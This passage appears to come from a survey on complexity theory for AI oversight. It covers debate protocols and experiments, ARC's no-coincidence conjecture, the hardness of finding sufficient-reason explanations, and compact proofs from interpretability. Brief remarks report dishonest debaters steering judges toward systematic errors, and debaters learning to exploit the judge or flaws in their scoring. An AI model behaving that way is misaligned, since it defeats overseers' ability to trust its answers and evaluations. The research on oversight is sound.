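In the last case, running about 4,100 debates gives a 99% chance of exposing a false claim. Each debate ends in one human judgement, so the person makes about 4,100 judgements instead of one. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion end points in the full tree.

This method doesn't help with the million-step computation. Both halves must be right at every split, so $\rho=2$, and over 20 levels $\rho^d$ is $2^{20}$ again. Bob can rerun a computation of that size and find the error himself, so this limitation matters mainly for arguments of the same form that are too large for him to search.

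Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not inspect. Any reliable checker then needs a number of judgements proportional to $\rho^d$. Single-prover proofs avoid such limits by using the formula itself, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could similarly "read the code" of human judgement. To get around the limit, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and reserving debate for the parts that rest on evidence.

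Few real arguments divide so neatly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems for the Alignment Project fund, says that most practical computations contain at least one unstable point. For example, debaters may begin by spelling out what a question means, and a mistake there can ruin the rest of the argument, however many papers they cite.

The institute also wants protocols that cope with systematic human error. The theorems assume that the person's final judgement is correct, but people tend to make the same mistakes about the same kinds of question, and a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards those questions. Repeating the debate or adding judges doesn't help much if everyone makes the same mistake. There is also a gap between best play and what training produces, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues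 that research on overseeing powerful machines should centre on learning.

### Debates with real judges

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two machines competed to convince a judge, a program that saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Neither machine could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's task much easier than weighing claims in words.

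*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments with language models up to 2024 and reports mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own.

Later experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one machine argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate consistently led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time. Models that judged as a particular kind of person reached 78.5%.

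Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after each debate.

| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
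|---|---|---|---|
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but their final accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own test gives no evidence that this rise was more than chance. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is also not significant at the usual threshold. When similar models discussed a debate as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one.

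This experiment tests whether hearing both sides helps a judge choose. It doesn't test the narrowing that the theorems describe, because the judges read the whole debate, and nobody split an argument or checked a final step. The debaters weren't specially trained to debate. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training through debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring, and a separate study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models can work with as few checks as the theory predicts.

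## Does every surprising regularity in a computation have a reason that can be written down?

A debate can only help a judge if there is an argument for the right answer. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a *no-coincidence principle*, which says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

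Gowers uses the principle to explain why mathematicians believe that π is *normal*, which roughly means that every digit appears equally often, although nobody has proved it. Suppose that 11% of the digits were threes. A million random digits usually contain 100,000 threes, give or take a few hundred, so an excess of 10,000 would be obvious. Nothing suggests a reason for such an excess, especially one that doesn't appear in the first million digits. Without a reason, it would be an outrageous coincidence, so π is probably normal.

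A reason need not be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Mathematicians can prove this bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, but they have a good informal explanation. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1. A natural count that includes both primes and these squares splits about equally between the two remainders, so more of the primes themselves have to leave remainder 3.

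### A conjecture about reversible circuits

The Alignment Research Center is a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. It hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks, and it believes explanations exist because it accepts Gowers's principle. In 2023 its researchers formulated a version of the principle precise enough to prove or refute.

Their version is about *reversible circuits*, in which every gate gives different inputs different outputs. A gate with three wires, for example, sends the eight possible patterns of bits to eight different patterns. The whole circuit $C$ is therefore also reversible, and it maps strings of $3n$ bits to strings of $3n$ bits. It has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros.

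The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

- for every $C$ with property $P$, $V$ accepts some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, $V$ accepts no $\pi$ at all.

A circuit that flips every bit has $P$, because an input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ ones. The advice could be the observation that each wire passes through one NOT gate and nothing else.

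A random circuit is very unlikely to have $P$ by luck. If it is deep enough, it should behave much like a random one-to-one map, though this is itself a conjecture. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each of their outputs ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. Treating these events as independent, the chance that none of them happens is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}=\Big((1-2^{-n})^{2^n}\Big)^{2^n}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

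For $n=10$, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of their outputs should also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$.

Whether that probability is small enough to make $P$ an outrageous coincidence depends on how many circuits there are. The Center suggests building a random circuit from $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, with three wires per gate. For $n=10$ this allows roughly $10^{6,400}$ circuits, so many should have $P$ by chance. For $n=20$ there are roughly $10^{56,000}$ circuits, but the probability is about $10^{-455,000}$, so none should have $P$ by chance. If one does, Gowers's principle implies that something in its structure is responsible.

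### Versions that failed

The Center first considered circuits that turn $n$ bits into a single bit and always output 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute a constant, so this property is not surprising. The verifier would also not need advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it got 1 every time.

The next attempt used circuits that turn $2n$ bits into $n$ bits and never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't help check this property, because even a random function outputs all zeros on only about one input in $2^n$, so a few trials would almost never find such an input even if one existed. But random circuits of this kind still tend to give the same output for many inputs. Reversible circuits cannot do that, so the Center chose them.

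An earlier version of the principle, about triangles in graphs, turned out to be true but uninteresting, according to a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Suppose a graph has three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1%. It will have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, and well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. A verifier can recognise graphs with that many triangles from a short advice string in time proportional to the number of edges, which is too short to count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. The Center concluded that these problems were not rich enough to test the principle.

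### Why 99% and not 100%

Suppose $V$ never accepted any circuit that lacks $P$. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short refutation. To see this, take a formula $F$ with $n$ variables, split the $3n$ bits into blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each, and define

$$C_F(x,y,z)=\begin{cases}(x,y,z)&\text{if }F(x)\text{ is true,}\\(x,y,\bar z)&\text{if }F(x)\text{ is false,}\end{cases}$$

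where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. This map is reversible, because applying it twice restores the input. Now let $z$ be all zeros. If $F(x)$ is true, the zeros stay and $P$ fails. If $F(x)$ is false, they become ones. So $C_F$ has $P$ exactly when no $x$ satisfies $F$. (The Center's footnote has "satisfiable" at this point, which is a slip for "unsatisfiable".)

For instance, the setting 10 satisfies $x_1\land\lnot x_2$, so that formula's circuit leaves the input 10 00 00 unchanged and lacks $P$. No setting satisfies $x_1\land\lnot x_1$, so its circuit turns every input ending in 00 into an output ending in 11, and it has $P$.

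Advice that $V$ accepts for $C_F$ would therefore be a refutation of $F$, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, one input can show that a circuit lacks $P$, so deciding whether a circuit has $P$ is a coNP problem. If NP equalled coNP, circuits with $P$ would have short witnesses that no circuit without $P$ has.

With 99%, the argument fails. Circuits built from formulas are such a tiny share of all circuits that $V$ may accept every one of them, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The Center's researchers also believe that NP and coNP differ. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they explain that almost all random objects look random, but not quite all. For example, a long random string almost always has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros. So $V$ could start by accepting any circuit with an unusual mix of gates, and this would rarely make it accept a random circuit.

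### Weaker than a proof

For random formulas, Feige and colleagues kept ordinary soundness but let some true claims go without a witness. The Center does the reverse:

| Kind of witness | When the claim is true | When the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (NP) | always exists | never exists |
| Refutation of random formulas | exists for almost all formulas | never exists |
| Advice for $V$ | always exists | may exist, but for at most 1% of random circuits |

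Some false acceptances are unavoidable. For example, a circuit might leave the first $n$ bits alone and scramble the other $2n$ with no discernible pattern. Only $2^n$ settings of those $2n$ bits end in $n$ zeros, and each gives an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that none does is about $1/e$, or 37%. So about 37% of these circuits have $P$, and the only reason anyone can give is that the first $n$ bits don't change, which made a lucky outcome possible. $V$ must accept all of that 37%, so it will presumably also accept the other 63%, which don't have $P$.

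A person who sees $V$ accept a circuit therefore learns little. Out of a million random circuits with $n=20$, $V$ may accept up to about 10,000, although almost certainly none of the million has $P$. Acceptance means the circuit has some feature that could lead to $P$.

The Alignment Research Center calls this kind of advice a *heuristic argument*. It typically assumes that the parts of a computation are unrelated until someone points out a connection. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example $(x_1\land x_2)\land(x_2\land x_3)$. Each bracket is true for a quarter of all settings of the variables, so if the brackets were unrelated, both would be true for one setting in 16. Pointing out that they share $x_2$ corrects the estimate to one in eight. Later evidence can overturn a heuristic argument in this way, but it can't overturn a valid proof.

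### Is the conjecture true?

The Center's case for the conjecture rests mostly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Its researchers do not expect a proof, because they think the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Their reason is that no one could rule out that some circuit has $P$ by chance. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, provided that $P$ is as rare as it seems. A refutation would then prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation.

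Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, as the Center acknowledges. Critics in the comment threads argue that some patterns hold for a very long time and then break, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. One of their examples, Skewes's number, is a poor counterexample. It concerns a standard estimate of how many primes lie below $x$, which is too high for every $x$ that anyone has checked but too low for some much larger $x$. There is a heuristic reason the estimate stays too high for so long, again to do with the squares of primes.

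A better objection is that most facts about arbitrary programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. The Center's researchers reply that such facts are usually not surprising. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to arise anywhere among the available statements. This reply deals with the objection's examples, but it does not show that every sufficiently unlikely coincidence has a short explanation, which is the point in dispute.

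De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked whether the 99% could be raised. Call a circuit *falsely accepted* if it lacks $P$ but $V$ accepts some advice for it. The advice, together with an input that breaks $P$, is a short witness of this. Recognising circuits that lack $P$ is NP-complete, so there is a fast translation $f$ such that $f(C)$ lacks $P$ exactly when $C$ is falsely accepted. A stricter verifier can then demand advice for both $C$ and $f(C)$:

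- If $C$ has $P$, it is not falsely accepted, so $f(C)$ has $P$ too and both pieces of advice exist.
- If $C$ is falsely accepted, $f(C)$ lacks $P$, so the stricter verifier rejects $C$ unless $V$ falsely accepts $f(C)$ as well.

If each round of this removes half of the false acceptances, 14 rounds reduce them from 1% to less than one in a million. The advice can become enormously longer with each round, so the method never reaches 100% and does not show that NP equals coNP. The method also assumes that each round removes at least some fixed share of the false acceptances. This is doubtful, since $f(C)$ is a very artificial circuit and $V$ might accept all circuits like it. De Bona finds the assumption reasonable but leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

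### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed replacing the circuits with random neural networks. In their version, the surprising property is that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. Different inputs give similar outputs in many random networks, so they had to avoid the problem that spoiled the Center's early versions.

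How similar two inputs remain as they pass through a network depends on the *activation function*, which the network applies to each number between layers. Suppose two inputs have correlation $k$ at one layer of a very wide network. If the activation function is $z^2$, their correlation at the next layer is $(1+2k^2)/3$, which approaches $\tfrac12$ over many layers. If the function is $z^2-1$, the next correlation is $k^2$, so a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.03 after five layers.

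Using an approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian is zero. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$, so it meets this condition only if that average is subtracted.

They did not settle the conjecture for these networks. If it is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain circuits that nobody can understand.

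### The matching sampling principle

The Center has since turned to a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps predict a network's average output. The usual way to estimate that average is *sampling*, which means running the network on random inputs. But sampling is bad at detecting rare events. The Center's researchers give the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

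The *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that explanations can always make up for not sampling. For every network design $M$ there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting $\theta$ of the weights there should be an explanation $\pi$, at most proportional to $\theta$ in length. Given $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator should take no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and satisfy

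$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error that $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples would give. The network has two inputs, $x$ and a random context $c$, because with $x$ alone, $\pi$ could just contain the average, whereas $\pi$ cannot list the answers for every context.

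The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term that the Center has not defined formally. Roughly, $G$'s estimates may never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, illustrates this with the share of numbers up to $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 530 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 53%, whereas a mechanistic estimator that starts from 50% would adjust only for the 1,000 checked numbers and give 50.000003%.

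The explanation $\pi$ is not a witness, because $G$ does not check it. The Center considered requiring $G$ to verify $\pi$, but would then multiply $G$'s time limit by the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, $G$ could take a billion times as long.

### Random networks, but not yet trained ones

The best results so far are for random multilayer perceptrons, networks whose layers each multiply their input by a table of weights and then apply an activation function. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output without running the network (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026). They start with the known distribution of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, the means, the correlations between pairs, and then the correlations among three or more values. For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, this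 immediately gives the average $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that the method reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach the same error. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and an $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. The table includes related problems from Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

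| Problem | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| Random network, 2 hidden layers | about 1,000 times better |
| Random network, 4 hidden layers | about 10 to 100 times better |
| Random network, 8 hidden layers | worse at the highest order of correlation tested |
| Number of solutions of a random 3-SAT formula | roughly equal or better |
| Permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s | worse |
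| Two-layer network with a trained second layer | partial progress in 2025, no full method |
| Fully trained network | no method with a guarantee |

The method does especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic does worse than guessing zero. However, these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

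Random networks need no explanation $\pi$, because they have no structure to point out. These successes therefore show only that the Center can make good predictions when nothing surprising happens, and are not evidence that every surprising regularity has a reason. Its researchers compare random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the inductive step, which is much harder. A contest described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000 in prizes, is also about random networks. On estimates that use structure, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

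Even when an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find from the weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that one can disguise a program so well that no fast method learns anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. The Center therefore wants to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In this version of the principle, finding the explanation should take at most a constant factor longer than training.

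### Reasons that people may not understand

The Center's researchers want an algorithm to read these explanations and use them to estimate, for example, the probability of a catastrophe. They write that they "do not seek an explanation that can be understood by humans", mainly because they think it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. An explanation may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible.

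To illustrate Gowers's principle, the Center describes a reason for extra threes in π that would make a listener say, "Oh, I get it now". The formal conjecture about circuits requires only a string of polynomial length that $V$ accepts, even if nobody gains that kind of understanding from it. The Center concedes that such a string might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

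## How short can an explanation of a neural network's answer be?

Suppose a model answers yes if most of five features are 1, and its input is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The first three features explain the answer, because it stays the same whatever the other two are. They are a *sufficient reason*, a set of input features whose values alone force the model's output. In symbols, a set $S$ is a sufficient reason for the answer of a model $M$ to an input $x$ if

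$$M(y)=M(x)\quad\text{for every input } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

No two features are enough here, since the other three could all be 0.

Suppose a model answers yes if an odd number of its 100 input bits are 1. Changing any bit changes the answer, so the only sufficient reason is the full list of 100 bits. Yet the rule fits in one line, and a person can apply it in about 17 minutes at ten seconds a bit.

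Conversely, suppose a model answers yes whenever its first feature is 1, and otherwise looks up the answer in an enormous table of coin tosses. One feature explains the answer for half of all inputs, but the model as a whole has no short description. A model can therefore have a short list of features that explains an answer without a short description of its rule, or the reverse.

A reader given a sufficient reason still has to confirm that the other features make no difference, so a sufficient reason alone is not a witness. Confirming this can be very hard even when the sufficient reason is the empty set. For example, the earlier discrepancy formula for 1,161 signs can be turned into a network with one hidden unit for each of its 41,970 clauses. Each unit outputs 1 if its clause fails, and the network answers yes exactly when every unit outputs 0. The formula has no solution, so the network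 always answers no, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for every answer. To confirm that, the reader needs a refutation like the 850 MB file that Konev and Lisitsa produced.

### Comparing kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer questions about their outputs. In its example, a journal uses a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get a paper accepted, or for a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as "more than 10 pages and a font size below 11 points". The author might also fix some features and ask how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance.

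They studied three kinds of model. A *decision diagram* is a chart of yes/no questions about features, with each feature appearing at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case. A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. *Multilayer networks* are the multilayer perceptrons of the previous section, with ReLU activations.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
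|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the rest give yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

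Perceptrons are easy to explain because one can rank their features by contribution. Suppose the score is $4a+3b+2c+d$, the answer is yes when the score is at least 5, and all four features are 1. If the other features were 0, $a$ alone would give only 4, but $a$ and $b$ would give 7, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. Counting is harder. A fast method can approximate the count for perceptrons, but probably no such method exists for multilayer networks.

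In a decision tree, the path an input follows is always a sufficient reason, though it may not be the smallest. For example, a tree could test $a$, then test $b$ on both branches and output the value of $b$. The path has two features, but $b$ alone is enough to determine the output.

Multilayer networks can simulate any formula, so questions about them can be as hard as SAT or harder. Finding a small sufficient reason is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because it requires determining whether *there is* a small set of features that fixes the answer *for all* values of the others. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that this is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025),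 even finding a reason within a factor of nearly $\sqrt n$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of features, is hard for the second level in the worst case.

An explanation could also be a formula instead of a list. In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest formula that has the same truth value as the model on the given input and guarantees that the model has that value whenever the formula does. This problem is also complete for the second level. In ordinary propositional logic, allowing formulas does not shorten the explanation of a single answer. If a formula explains a yes, we can keep just one part of each "or" that is true for this input, which leaves a list of feature values that still forces the answer. Explaining the 100-bit model's answer therefore still takes all 100 bits.

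Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their classes measure what people find understandable. By their standard, decision trees are easier to interpret than multilayer networks, but a person can work through a three-neuron network by hand and cannot read a tree with a billion branches.

### Hard to find, or not there

These results are about *finding* short reasons in the worst case and do not show that short reasons are rare. In the 100-bit model, by contrast, the only sufficient reason is trivial to find but cannot be short.

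Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, measure whether short reasons exist by a model's *average certificate complexity*, $\mathcal C(f)$. This is the size of the smallest sufficient reason, averaged over all inputs. For a model that answers yes only if ten features are all 1, a single 0 explains any no, and only one of the 1,024 inputs needs all ten features. The average is

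$$\mathcal C(f)=\frac{1{,}023\cdot1+1\cdot10}{1{,}024}\approx1.01.$$

The shortest sufficient reason has an average of 3 features for the majority of five and 100 for the 100-bit model. If a model with 100 features took all its answers from a table of coin tosses, the average would be about 96. A search method cannot find short sufficient reasons in such a model, because hardly any exist.

When the average is small, Blanc and colleagues can find short explanations efficiently if the explanations may be slightly wrong. A set of features is an *$\varepsilon$-error certificate* if filling in all the other features at random changes the answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Allowing a small error can shorten an explanation from 100 features to one. Suppose a model with 100 binary features outputs its first feature, except that it answers 0 on the 99 inputs whose only 0 comes after the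 first place. For the input with 100 ones, the only exact sufficient reason is the whole input. But if only the first feature is kept, filling in the rest at random changes the answer less than once in $10^{27}$ times.

Their method works for all but a share $\delta$ of random inputs. It returns a certificate whose size is polynomial in $\mathcal C(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, however many features the model has. It only needs to run the model, not to look inside it:

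1. Measure the model's *noise sensitivity*, which is the chance that redrawing a few features at random changes the answer. Find the feature whose value, once fixed, lowers this the most.
2. Fix that feature to its value in the input, and repeat with the features that remain.
3. After a set number of rounds, test the chosen features by filling in the others at random.

The method in effect follows one path through a decision tree that may be far too large to build. A theorem by Clifford Smyth guarantees that if $\mathcal C(f)$ is small, a fairly shallow tree gives nearly the same answers as the model.

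Noise sensitivity can help identify relevant features that a measure of predictability fails to pick out. An earlier method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin adds whichever feature makes the answer most predictable. If the answer depends on whether two particular features out of 100 are equal, knowing only one of them leaves a 50% chance of each answer. The earlier method may therefore add all 98 irrelevant features before the two relevant ones. But fixing either relevant feature roughly halves the noise sensitivity, so the method of Blanc and colleagues can identify them.

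This does not contradict the hardness results, because the method may fail on some inputs and the theorem limits certificate size relative to the model's average, not the smallest certificate for the given input. The polynomial in the proof is also huge. It grows with the sixth power of $\mathcal C(f)$ and at least the 27th power of $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, the second factor alone is at least $10^{54}$, far more than the number of features in any model. The certificates may be much smaller in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

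Allowing errors causes another problem, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) identifies as a reason that even locally minimal explanations are hard to compute. Adding a feature can make an approximate reason fail, though it never does this to an exact sufficient reason. Suppose a model answers yes if $a$ or $b$ is 1, and the input has $a=0$ and $b=1$. With nothing fixed, 75% of inputs give yes. With $a$ fixed at 0, only 50% do. A program therefore cannot assume that a set is minimal just because removing any one feature makes it worse.

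### Selecting features against an opponent

Blanc and colleagues assume that the features are independent coin tosses, but the pixels of a photograph are not. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) drops that assumption and evaluates the selected features on the data itself. A program called Merlin picks a few features of each input, and a classifier called Arthur has to name the class from those alone.

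Merlin and Arthur could cheat by agreeing on a code. If every photograph shows both fruit and fish, Merlin could pick the fruit for one class and the fish for the other. Arthur would always be right, although neither is evidence of the class. The method adds an adversary, Morgana, who picks features to make Arthur name the wrong class. She defeats the code by picking the fish where Merlin would have picked the fruit. Arthur can avoid being fooled by refusing to name a class when the features are not convincing.

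If Arthur rarely fails against either of them, then the features Merlin selects determine the class on nearly all of the data. The few exceptions can still make a feature uninformative over the whole collection. Suppose 1,000 photographs of one class each show a different fruit, and 1,000 of the other class each show a different fish. Each class also has one odd photograph, which shows all 1,000 of the other class's objects. Arthur can take fruit as evidence for the first class and fish as evidence for the second, and he fails only on the two odd photographs. But a pear appears in exactly two photographs, one from each class, so it reveals nothing about the class, whereas without the odd photographs it would determine the class.

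The guarantee assumes the strongest possible Morgana. In practice she is another trained program, so Arthur's success against her is good evidence only if she is good at finding his mistakes. Debate has the same weakness because it relies on an opponent who can find the error.

### Circuits inside a network

A list of input features leaves out what happens between input and output. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to describe this, often by looking for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons that produces the answer. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the full network when every other neuron is turned off.

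For a single input, finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete. Checking one is easy because it only requires running the remaining neurons. But a match on a single yes/no answer explains little, because many unrelated sets of neurons may also answer yes. A more useful circuit matches the network on every input. Finding such a circuit is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and checking it means ruling out exceptions among all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers find circuits that look right on test data but fail elsewhere. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest.

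Some more modest tasks remain feasible:

- One can find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot do without. Switch off the neurons in any order. If the answer is wrong by the end, it must change at some step, and repeated halving finds such a step in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons.
- One can find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other inputs, by running the examples and looking.
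- One can check whether an answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a small chosen set. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations.

A popular automated method removes components one at a time as long as the output hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones, since it runs in polynomial time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches for circuits using network verifiers, programs that can prove a statement about a whole range of inputs.

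### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers need a way to tell whether they have understood a circuit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. If the explanation is good, the proof should be much shorter than one that runs the network on every input.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights, and on average they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to. If the four numbers are 50, 49 and two much smaller ones, 50 gets about 77% of the attention.

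Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and outputs a lower limit on the accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this limit is never too high for any network of this design. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
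| The whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with parts treated separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. If the network is right on inputs like 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, in every relevant order, then it is also right on 50, 20, 30, 10. The program therefore only has to examine inputs with at most three different numbers.

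The shorter proofs save work by using worst-case bounds for anything they do not calculate. Suppose one part of a network adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts it, so the two always cancel. If $y$ is between 0 and 63, a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately must allow for a total of $-63$. Separating out the terms that depend on $y$ and bounding them together avoids much of this loss. A similar correction accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

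Gross and colleagues could not make the proofs much shorter because of small errors with no visible pattern. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. The product is almost entirely the pattern "more attention to larger numbers", which is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern. Multiplying out the tables confirms this but takes many steps. Simplifying each table first would take fewer steps and cause only a small error per table, but the proof would have to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. That makes the error limit orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy limit useless.

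In reality the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation that people can understand. If so, even a perfect search would not find a short worst-case proof. They suggest settling for heuristic arguments, which need not assume the worst case.

A person working 40 hours a week would need nearly three years to follow even the proofs with $2^{21}$ operations, which are about a network that picks the largest of four numbers. As with the parity witnesses for random formulas, a person can read the general argument and leave the calculation to a machine.

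### Beyond toy networks

Later work used the same test to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) explains networks that learned to combine elements of a group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Its explanation gave tighter accuracy limits from shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which suggests that the earlier ones were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to prove limits on what a layer can do, using a number of steps proportional to the layer's number of weights. A proof that depends on every weight can't be much shorter, since checking it requires reading them all.

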